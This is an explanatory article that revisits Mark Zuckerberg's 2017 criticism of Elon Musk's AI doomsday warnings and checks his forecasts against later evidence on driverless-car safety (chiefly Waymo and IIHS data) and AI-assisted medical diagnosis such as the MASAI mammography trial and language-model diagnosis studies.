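# Mark Zuckerberg's 2017 attack on AI doomsday warnings, and how his forecasts turned out

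## What Zuckerberg said in July 2017 and how Musk replied

During a livestream on 23 July 2017, a viewer asked Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook (now Meta), about Elon Musk's fears of artificial intelligence (AI). Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX and had co-founded the AI laboratory OpenAI, had told American state governors that AI threatened civilisation. Zuckerberg called spreading "doomsday scenarios" irresponsible and predicted that AI would greatly improve people's lives within five to ten years, citing safer cars and better medical diagnosis. Musk replied two days later that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited".

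Most of those ten years have passed, so Zuckerberg's predictions are fairly easy to check, as long as one is careful about what he predicted. His complaint about doomsday warnings is harder to judge. A doomsday warning here means a claim that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe for humanity, such as extinction or a lasting loss of human control.

### Musk's warning to the governors

On 15 July 2017 Musk took questions from Brian Sandoval, then governor of Nevada, at the National Governors Association's summer meeting in Rhode Island. Sandoval asked whether robots would take everybody's jobs. According to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, Musk began his answer by calling AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" and distinguished it from car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food, which hurt some people but do not endanger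 society as a whole. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*, reported the session the same day and described Musk as unusually subdued.

Musk gave two reasons for regulating AI. The first was that governments normally set up a regulator only years after an industry has done harm and the public has protested. He thought this was tolerable for cars and aircraft because their failures could not end civilisation, but said that waiting for AI to do harm would be "too late". The second was that a company that holds back while its rivals build AI gets crushed, and its shareholders know it, so no company can be careful alone. A regulator could tell all of them to "pause and make sure this is safe" and let them continue once it was satisfied.

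Musk gave the governors no date for the catastrophe, but he described one way trouble might start. An investment fund tells its AI to maximise the value of a portfolio, and the AI buys defence shares, bets against consumer shares and starts a war. Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, traced this scenario to an earlier documentary by Werner Herzog. Musk also returned to Sandoval's question, saying that robots would do everything better than people and that transport would be among the first things to "go fully autonomous".

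A few days later, at a conference about the International Space Station, Musk described the regulator he wanted. It would at first only gather "insight" and would write rules afterwards, Crosbie reported in *Elon Musk Explains How A.I. is Advancing "Like a Tidal Wave"*. Musk wanted to hurry because of what he called a "double exponential". Computer hardware and the number of talented programmers were both growing exponentially, he argued, so people would always underestimate AI's progress.

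### Zuckerberg's answer, claim by claim

On Sunday 23 July, Zuckerberg smoked meat in his Palo Alto backyard and took questions in a Facebook Live stream that lasted nearly 90 minutes. Shankar writes in *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg says Elon Musk's AI 'doomsday' predictions* that around the 50-minute mark, Zuckerberg came to a question from a viewer named Scott Townend. Townend had watched an interview in which Musk named AI as his largest fear, and he wanted to know what Zuckerberg thought.

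The Zuckerberg Files, an archive at Marquette University, keeps its full transcripts and videos behind a password, so the wording in circulation comes mostly from reporters' transcriptions. The longest press transcript is in IBTimes UK's *Mark Zuckerberg calls Elon Musk's 'doomsday' warnings about artificial intelligence 'irresponsible'*. Shead's *Elon Musk Says Mark Zuckerberg's Understanding of AI Is 'Limited'* has a separate transcription of much of the answer, which differs only in small words. Both leave out the only sentence that gives a date, which Shankar and Axios quote in full and PCMag quotes in part.

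Zuckerberg began by saying he was "an optimistic person in general" and especially so about AI. He said he did not understand people who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios". He called this "really negative" and said that "in some ways" it was "pretty irresponsible". He did not name Musk, as Torres (2017) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg trade insults over future robot invasion*, but the question he was answering made the target clear.

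Zuckerberg then said that over the "next five to 10 years" AI would "deliver so many improvements in the quality of our lives". He did not say how large the improvements would be or which countries would see them. He mentioned cars and medicine as examples, but did not tie the dates specifically to either.

Zuckerberg said AI was "already helping us basically diagnose disease better" and match patients with suitable drugs. That was a claim about 2017, so later events can't make it a successful prediction. He also predicted that AI would "help a whole lot of people get treated", including people who had lacked access to good care.

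Zuckerberg said car crashes were still among the top causes of death, and "if you can eliminate that with AI" the result would be "just a dramatic improvement". He was describing what an end to road deaths would be worth, not predicting it by 2027, so it would be unfair to count the deaths that continue against him. But he did make a more modest, unconditional forecast. PCMag quotes him as saying that self-driving cars are "going to be safer than people driving cars", and Shead paraphrases the same thought. He also spoke of cars "that aren't going to have accidents" while arguing that anyone against AI must be against safer cars. Taken literally, this means cars that never crash, but it is probably better to treat it as loose talk than as a forecast.

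Zuckerberg also made a concession that the shorter reports tended to leave out. He said that technology can be used for good and bad, and that "you need to be careful about how you build it", what you build and how people will use it. The Los Angeles Times, in *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg clash over the future of artificial intelligence* (2017), summarised him as saying that the benefits far outweigh any potential consequences, but neither of the two longer transcripts contains that comparison. In them, he does object to delay, saying that he found people who argue for "slowing down the process of building AI" to be "really questionable".

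The two men did disagree here, since Musk had asked for regulators with the power to make companies slow down. They sounded much alike on the need for care.

### "I've talked to Mark about this"

Early on Tuesday 25 July, a Twitter user shared a local business paper's story with the line that Zuckerberg had blasted Musk's warnings. Musk replied: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." He gave no argument and did not say what Zuckerberg had failed to understand. When another user asked him to win over the sceptics with a well-written blog piece, Musk answered, "Movie on the subject coming soon…", as Samuelson (2017) reported in *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg's Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*.

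Musk and Zuckerberg had talked about AI before the tweet. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) describes a dinner at Zuckerberg's home on 19 November 2014. That August, Musk had recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and had written that AI was potentially "more dangerous than nukes". (Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every intellectual task.) Zuckerberg thought this was alarmist and invited Musk over, along with two leading researchers from Facebook's new AI laboratory and two other Facebook executives. The Facebook side spent the meal trying to change Musk's mind, without success. "I genuinely believe this is dangerous," Musk told the table, according to Yann LeCun, who led the laboratory and was at the dinner.

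LeCun worked for Zuckerberg, and neither Zuckerberg nor Musk would discuss the evening in detail with Metz, so this account is one side's memory of it. It records Musk's conviction but not the arguments Facebook's people made to him. It also doesn't show whether Zuckerberg understood the subject poorly or Musk simply disagreed with him.

Musk evidently thought that Facebook's circle had technical knowledge. Metz writes that a few weeks after the dinner, Musk telephoned LeCun to ask for the names of top AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving project. But technical knowledge did not guarantee reliable forecasts. In January 2016, Google's DeepMind laboratory unveiled a machine that could beat a professional at the board game Go, two weeks after LeCun had called such a machine unlikely.

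Others accused Musk of ignorance in turn. AIwire's *Regulate AI?* quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks complaining that people who call AI an existential threat "don't work in AI themselves".

Zuckerberg posted on Facebook again on the evening of the tweet, after a Facebook research paper won a prize at a computer vision conference (Marquette archive, *Zuckerberg Facebook post about Congrats to FB Team for Best Paper Award*, 2017). He explained his optimism by writing that progress in basic research improves systems "across so many different fields", and he listed medical diagnosis, self-driving cars, Facebook's News Feed and search results (quoted in Teslarati, *Zuckerberg weighs in on AI after Musk's criticism of "limited" understanding*). He did not mention Musk. Vanian read the prize as a hint that Zuckerberg knew more about AI than Musk allowed, which is a plausible inference. Zuckerberg's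 post gave a reason to expect gains in cars and medicine together, which he had only asserted in the livestream, but it gave no figure or deadline.

Musk explained his position a week later on a Tesla earnings call. *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec, 2017) printed his remarks in full. He wanted government to gain "insight" into AI, which he distinguished from oversight, and then decide on rules. He said he was not asking anyone to stop developing AI, and added, "I do think there are great benefits to AI". This was milder than his earlier remarks to the governors about making companies pause.

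On 23 July 2026, nine years to the day after the livestream, Zuckerberg again set out an optimistic view of AI, alongside a video advertisement that accuses some of Meta's competitors of promoting fear, according to Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026).

### How to score the promises

Counted from the livestream, "five to 10 years" means July 2022 to July 2027. As of early December 2026, about seven months remain, so any verdict is provisional. But seven months will rarely overturn a verdict on matters that change as slowly as national health and road statistics.

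Zuckerberg's promise is precise only about dates, so whether he kept it depends heavily on how one reads "so many improvements". On the weak reading, AI has to bring a measured benefit somewhere in real use. It would be enough for driverless cars in one city to crash less than human drivers, or for AI to help doctors find more cancers in one screening programme. On the strong reading, the benefit has to be large enough to show in national figures, such as a country's annual road deaths or its death rate from a disease.

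Zuckerberg's own words give some support to each reading. "Safer than people driving cars" compares one kind of driver with another, so a small fleet could satisfy it. "The quality of our lives" and "a whole lot of people" suggest a much broader claim. A fair assessment has to report the results under both readings, because the broad one alone could hold him to a transformation he never quite promised, while the narrow one alone could let a single good trial outweigh disappointing national figures.

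Zuckerberg would earn little credit as a forecaster even if his prediction clearly succeeded on the weak reading, that AI would be of some help to some doctors in 2027. By his own account, AI was already helping doctors in 2017, so the prediction only required that help to continue, and hardly anyone expected it to stop.

When an event occurs, the odds that one forecaster understands the world better than another are multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities the two gave to that event. Neither Zuckerberg nor Musk gave probabilities, but suppose an optimist had given a 99% chance that AI would bring some measured medical benefit by 2027, and a sceptic 95%. If the benefit arrived, the odds would move in the optimist's favour by a factor of only 99/95, or about 1.04. If the optimist had instead given a 30% chance that AI would halve a country's road deaths by 2027, and the sceptic 2%, the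 odds would move by a factor of 15 if it happened. Zuckerberg didn't put a number on the benefits he forecast, which made his forecast likely to come true and therefore weak evidence of foresight if it did.

The forecasts are also hard to treat as a contest between the two men, because Musk expected the benefits too. He told the governors that transport would be among the first things to become fully autonomous, he was building self-driving cars himself, and a week after the tweet he spoke of AI's "great benefits". If cars and diagnosis have improved as Zuckerberg said they would, that counts in favour of both men. AIwire complained at the time that they seemed to be talking past each other, Zuckerberg about systems that do one defined job, such as driving or reading a scan, and Musk about a future system with far more general abilities. Success with single-job systems is weak evidence about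 the dangers of a more general one.

"Irresponsible" is a value judgement about how people were behaving in 2017, so no crash statistic can confirm it. A warning that something could happen may be responsible or reckless whether or not it happens. Judging Zuckerberg's charge requires asking what grounds people had for their warnings when they gave them, and what good or harm the warnings then did.

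## The promise of safer cars

Zuckerberg's forecast that self-driving cars would be safer than human drivers now has a fair test, though mostly on the cars of one company. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since added San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and its competitors do not, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so outsiders cannot work out how often the competitors' cars crash per mile. (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American car insurers fund.)

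### Waymo's crashes and the human benchmark

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel. On its safety data page, Waymo compares the crashes on those miles with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, and 82% fewer that caused any injury. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

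There is far more evidence for the second percentage than for the first. Waymo says that the 95% represents 55 fewer serious crashes, which implies that human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo's cars had 3. For crashes with any injury, the same calculation gives about 1,024 expected and 183 observed. Chance has little effect on a count of 183, but a count of 3 could easily have been 1 or 6. By the usual formula for rare events, 3 crashes are compatible with a true average of about 0.6 to 8.8, so the real reduction could be roughly 85% to 99%. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) quotes Waymo's claim that its cars are "more than 10 times safer" than the average driver. That fits the serious crashes, but for all injury crashes the ratio is between five and six.

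Deaths are rarer still, and Waymo does not compare them separately because it has too few miles for a firm answer. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the full IIHS paper, counted 4,895 cases of a human driver being involved in a fatal crash over about 222 billion non-freeway miles in the areas where Waymo ran. That is about 2.2 per 100 million miles, or roughly six over the whole distance Waymo has driven. Waymo would need to have had one or none for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Waymo also cites its own simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But these simulations cover only crashes that humans got into, and a computer driver might cause other kinds.

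The comparison depends heavily on how Waymo builds the benchmark. Waymo starts with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It then weights the human crash rate towards the districts where its taxis drive most, because dense city streets have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. The average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed cars per mile with human crashes per mile would make Waymo look nearly twice as bad as it is.

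Waymo has to report every injury crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, whereas human drivers often don't call the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach police records, so Waymo raises the human figure for crashes with any injury to compensate. Without this correction, the expected number of crashes falls from 1,024 to about 696 (1,024 × 0.68), and Waymo's 183 crashes are 74% fewer than expected instead of 82%. The comparison of serious crashes doesn't include this correction.

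In a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the first 56.7 million driverless miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. The largest improvement was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 96% lower than that of human drivers, with a margin of error from 87% to 99%. Waymo did not do significantly worse than people in any of the eleven types, but some types had so few crashes that the study could have missed a modest increase.

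### What outsiders found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has done the best independent check. Teoh and colleagues read companies' reports of crashes involving driverless cars and supervised test cars from July 2021 to December 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They classed only 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads as reportable, even though they included doubtful cases. Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 64 of the reportable crashes, over about 50 million miles. Their rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

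The two injury figures, 82% from Waymo and 81% from IIHS, agree less closely than they seem to because the methods differ. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and IIHS's is 1.27. IIHS used the whole urban area and only the crashes in police records, while Waymo added unreported crashes and gave more weight to the busy streets its taxis use. Waymo also counts more injury crashes by its own cars, 0.67 per million miles compared with IIHS's 0.31. Both methods show a reduction in San Francisco, 90% by Waymo's and 76% by IIHS's. IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds there. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but this is based on two crashes.

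Insurance claims provide another check that does not depend on the police. Waymo describes a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million driverless miles, that found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers generate. The reduction was 90% compared with people driving recent models, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains little of the gap. But Swiss Re worked with Waymo on the study. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that NAMIC, an American insurers' association, still wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of losses before insurers price automated miles differently.

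*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all driverless operators, which doesn't require mileage data. This method cannot show whether the cars crash less often, but its results are consistent with Waymo's large safety gains at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes.

### What the crash figures leave out

In January, six months before the IIHS study, Zipper (2026) answered the title question of *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* with "We Don't Know". That answer now looks too cautious for injury crashes on the city streets where Waymo runs, but it still seems right for deaths, freeways, snow and other companies. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars keep to urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, and none of its large service areas gets much snow.

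Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that IIHS examined, nobody was in the Waymo. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not a seat is occupied, and that crashes with an airbag deployment have also fallen by 82%. This is a good reply, although it leaves unclear exactly how much the empty seats contribute to the reduction.

The benchmark is an average that also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that a car can beat this average without being "safe", because a sober, attentive human beats it too. The average is still the right comparison for judging Zuckerberg's claim, since he spoke of "people driving cars", not good drivers.

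A more awkward gap in the crash figures is dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. Streetsblog NYC (2026) reported that Waymos in Austin and Atlanta kept passing the extended stop arms of school buses as children got off, and that the cars often pull into bike lanes to pick up and drop off passengers. Yarin and Anand (2026), who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, add in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that a ride can go badly wrong for a passenger without the car hitting anything.

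### Deaths, shutdowns and recalls

Other companies' records are a reason not to generalise from Waymo. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's safety driver had been looking at a phone. Uber later stopped developing self-driving cars. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car run by Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, and the Cruise car dragged her along the road. Cruise stopped driverless operations that month.

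*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless operations in San Francisco with human ride-hail driving and found that Cruise crashed significantly more often per mile, while Waymo crashed less often. So in 2023, six years after the livestream, whether a driverless taxi was safer than a human driver depended on which company ran it.

Waymo also had safety problems in 2026. One of its cars hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries, and federal investigators opened an inquiry. In November, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). By the end of the month, Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which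 still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

Waymo's crash comparison already counts the crashes that faulty software caused, so a recall does not refute it. But Hawkins (2026) writes in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* that software fixes have not always solved the problem, and the safety researcher Phil Koopman told Streetsblog NYC that big software changes can introduce new problems. Good results from past versions are therefore only partial evidence about the next version, and even weaker evidence about freeway driving, which the comparison excludes.

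### One mile in fifteen thousand

Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. That is about 208 million miles a year. Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, about 15,000 times as many.

Human drivers covering Waymo's annual distance would be involved in about five fatal crashes at the rate IIHS found on similar roads. Even if Waymo's cars had none, the country's annual road deaths would barely change. To cut national road deaths by 1%, driverless cars that prevented nine deaths in ten would need to cover about 1.1% of all miles, roughly 170 times Waymo's present mileage. Waymo estimates that its cars prevent one crash with a serious injury or death every eight days, or about 45 a year.

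According to NHTSA, about 37,500 people died on US roads in 2017. Deaths peaked at about 43,200 in 2021 and fell to an estimated 39,300 in 2024. The total was thus higher in 2024, well inside Zuckerberg's forecast window, than in the year he spoke. NHTSA estimated 17,140 deaths for the first half of 2025, about 8% fewer than in the same months of 2024. If deaths fell at that rate for the whole year, the 2025 total would be around 36,000, slightly below the 2017 figure.

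Driverless cars cannot explain the fall from the peak. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles, a distance over which human drivers would have been involved in about one fatal crash. Annual deaths fell by nearly 4,000 in that time. Much of the fall probably happened because driving habits returned to normal after speeding, drunk driving and not wearing a seat belt had become more common during the pandemic. Any effect of AI on the national total would have to come mainly from technology in ordinary cars.

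### Automatic braking and other driver assistance

Driver assistance systems help a human driver, who remains responsible for the car. The most important one for this question is automatic emergency braking, which detects an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver does not. According to Waymo's page, it reduces crashes in which the equipped car runs into the back of another by about 50%. Such crashes are about a quarter of the total, so the system prevents roughly one crash in eight. It probably prevents a smaller share of deaths, because running into the car in front is usually less deadly than a head-on crash or hitting a pedestrian.

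Millions of cars have this equipment, so it has surely prevented far more crashes than Waymo has. But Zuckerberg deserves little credit for foreseeing it, because in March 2016, more than a year before the livestream, twenty carmakers had promised American regulators that they would make it standard on nearly all new cars by September 2022.

How much of this is AI is also debatable. A basic system measures the distance and closing speed to the car in front, often by radar, and brakes when they cross a fixed threshold, which takes no machine learning. Newer systems, which use cameras and neural networks trained to recognise cars and pedestrians, better fit what Zuckerberg meant. The 50% was not measured separately for the two kinds of system.

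NHTSA issued a rule in 2024 that requires automatic emergency braking, including for pedestrians, on new passenger cars from September 2029. Carmakers challenged it in court in January 2025. Even on its original timetable, the rule takes effect two years after the forecast window closes. NHTSA expected it to save at least 360 lives a year, which is under 1% of current road deaths and often smaller than the year-to-year change in the total.

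Systems that steer as well as brake have a more doubtful record. NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in 2021 after cars using it hit parked emergency vehicles. Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings to inattentive drivers, and NHTSA later tied at least 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse of the system. IIHS says such systems carry risks that driverless cars do not, because drivers' attention fades during the monotonous task of supervising a machine and many drivers trust the technology too much.

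### Musk's own forecasts about cars

Musk made much more definite predictions about self-driving cars than Zuckerberg did, and he got them wrong. In October 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla had none that year. It opened a paid service in Austin in June 2025, with a handful of cars and an employee in the passenger seat of each. It began carrying some passengers there without an employee in January 2026.

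Musk, who had called Zuckerberg's understanding "limited", was the worse forecaster on self-driving cars, at least about dates. The comparison slightly favors Zuckerberg, because his vaguer forecast was harder to get wrong. Musk was right that driverless taxis would come, but another company introduced them first.

### The verdict on cars

Zuckerberg's promise about cars has come true if it is read weakly, as predicting a measured benefit somewhere in real use. Waymo's cars injure people much less often per mile than human drivers do on comparable streets, a result the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reached separately from Waymo. The failures of Uber and Cruise show that this success was not obvious in 2017, though Musk expected it too.

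If the promise was of a benefit visible in national figures, it has failed so far. Driverless cars account for far too few miles to have a visible effect, and nobody has separated the effect of driver assistance from the other factors that affect the death toll. Even if Waymo doubled its fleet by July 2027, it would drive only about one in every 7,700 miles driven in the United States.

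## The promise of better diagnosis

Zuckerberg forecast safer cars, but he said that AI was "already" improving diagnosis in 2017.

### What clinics had in 2017

Zuckerberg had some reason to be impressed by AI diagnosis. In December 2016, Gulshan and colleagues at Google reported that a neural network trained on about 128,000 photographs of the retina could spot diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, about as well as eye doctors. Two months later, Esteva and colleagues at Stanford reported that another network matched 21 dermatologists at telling skin cancers from harmless growths. But both teams tested their networks on stored images, and the results didn't affect any patient's care.

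Clinics were using older software with a poorer record. Since 1998, American radiologists had had access to computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious spots on a mammogram (a breast X-ray). In 2015 Lehman and colleagues compared about 496,000 mammograms read with such software and 130,000 read without it. The software did not improve accuracy on any measure.

In April 2018, after the livestream, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first diagnostic AI that could work without a doctor. It examines photographs of the retina in an ordinary clinic and tells staff whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist. In a trial with 900 diabetic patients, it detected diabetic eye disease in 87% of those who had it and correctly cleared 91% of those who didn't, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses.

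So Zuckerberg's "already" was premature. In 2017 there were good laboratory results, but hardly any evidence that AI was improving diagnosis for patients.

### The Swedish breast screening trial

The best evidence from the forecast window comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish randomised trial led by Kristina Lång of Lund University. The trial enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 and assigned them by chance to AI-supported screening or the usual method, so that researchers could attribute differences in outcome to the AI.

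Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden, as they did for half the women in the trial. For the other half, software first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

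These rates and their totals come from the raw counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), so the rounded figures do not always add up.

| Per 1,000 women screened | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 | +1.4 |
| Cancers found in the next two years | 1.5 | 1.8 | −0.2 |
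| All cancers found | 7.9 | 6.7 | +1.2 |
| False alarms | 15 | 14 | +1 |

Screening found 29% more cancers, with a margin of error from 9% to 51%, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings, roughly 1,100 per 1,000 women instead of 2,000.

Finding more cancers does not always help patients. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble, and finding one (overdiagnosis) exposes a woman to unnecessary treatment. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors find between two screening rounds and which the first round may have missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, reported 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without.

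That is 12% fewer, and ecancer's article attributes the difference to AI. But the margin of error runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be chance. The researchers had set out to show only that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they narrowly succeeded. Women in the AI group also had fewer interval cancers of aggressive types, 43 compared with 59, but that difference could also be chance.

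The first two rows of the table show that AI helped radiologists find 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, yet only 0.2 fewer cancers appeared over the next two years. If all the extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, these later cases, called interval cancers, would have almost disappeared. Chance aside, most of the extra cancers must be ones that would have surfaced later, perhaps at the next screening, or never. Early detection may save lives when a cancer would have surfaced later, but it harms women whose cancer would never have surfaced.

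*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, written by an expert panel, is optimistic because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is encouraging, but some small invasive cancers also grow slowly. Later screening rounds should show more clearly whether AI mostly finds dangerous cancers sooner. If it does, radiologists should find fewer of them in the same women in those rounds.

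MASAI did not measure deaths. Lång told Live Science that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality" (*'A second set of eyes'*). That may be right in general, but the rate has not clearly improved in this trial. The trial's firmest result is that screening with AI needed far fewer readings and was not much less safe. Many Swedish regions have started to adopt the method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

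### Routine use in Germany

The German study PRAIM covered far more women but did not assign them randomly. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed the screening of 461,818 women at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Radiologists chose whether to use AI for each mammogram. The software labelled the least suspicious images as normal and alerted radiologists if they found nothing suspicious in an image it had rated highly suspicious.

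With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and they did not call more women back for tests. These rates are adjusted, and the raw rates were 6.4 and 6.0. The adjustment is reasonable because radiologists tended to use AI on easier cases, but most of the reported gain depends on it. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

Overdiagnosis is a greater concern in PRAIM than in MASAI. Radiologists who used AI found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and about 60% of these extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk duct and in some women never will. They also found slightly fewer invasive tumours of the highest grade, which tend to be the most dangerous.

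### What AI does to doctors' judgement

AI has brought a similar gain in colonoscopy, but it may also weaken doctors' skills. Sánchez reviews a randomised trial of 685 patients in which software that highlights growths on the doctor's screen raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40% to 55%. But in 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported that 19 experienced Polish doctors had become worse at finding adenomas without AI after their clinics introduced it. They found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months after.

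This comparison is an early warning of lost skill, not proof, because it was not randomised and the patients may have differed between the two periods. MASAI did not test whether radiologists who had used the software got worse at working without it, so it cannot settle the question for mammography.

Doctors may also trust AI when it is wrong. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The most experienced rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The researchers made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, far more than real software would, so the experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists but not how often this does harm in practice. The MASAI trial measured radiologists and software together, so its result already includes any such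 harm.

A warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did badly on its own. Epic, which makes hospital record software, supplied it to hundreds of American hospitals before anyone had tested it independently. When outsiders checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had not noticed, and could hardly have, because they see alerts one patient at a time. The check dates from 2021, before the period Zuckerberg's forecast covers, so it is better evidence of how carelessly hospitals adopted AI than of the quality of current software.

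### Diagnosis by language models

Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, can suggest a diagnosis from a description of a patient, and they do very well on written cases. In 2025 Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reported that their system, running on an OpenAI model, solved about 80% of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors solved about 20%, though they had to work without colleagues or reference books.

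Access to such a model does not automatically make doctors better at diagnosis. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that a doctor can check a marked spot on an X-ray at a glance, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes about as much thought as making one. This is plausible, but the trial did not test it.

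Researchers have also studied language models in working clinics, most extensively at Penda Health, a Kenyan chain of primary care clinics. Its AI Consult tool reads a clinician's notes during the visit and warns of likely mistakes. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*. But Penda and OpenAI staff ran the study themselves, and fewer errors do not necessarily mean healthier patients.

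A University of Birmingham team then led a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics, with results released in June 2026. The trial assigned 52 clinical officers, who treat patients but are not doctors, to use the AI tool and 51 to work without it. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not, ReachMD reports. The difference was not statistically significant. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the tool as safe and reports that it improved clinical decisions.

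The trial is weaker evidence against the tool than it looks. It covered more than 9,600 patients, but only about 100 treatments failed in each group. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with a range from 20% fewer failures to 40% more. Two weeks is also too short for some benefits to appear. One clinical officer, Njeri, told a reporter that AI Consult had helped her catch a baby's heart defect, "something I would have missed on any other day" (Michigan Public (2026)). Such a diagnosis could matter a lot to one child without changing the trial's average. The tool ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so newer models might do better.

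Members of the public who consult a chatbot have no clinician to correct them. Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use either a chatbot or whatever they would normally use at home. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using them did so in less than 35%, no better than the people without a chatbot. Chatbot users often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the answer. These models were also from 2024, and better ones may prompt users for the missing details, but high scores on written cases do not guarantee useful advice for people at home.

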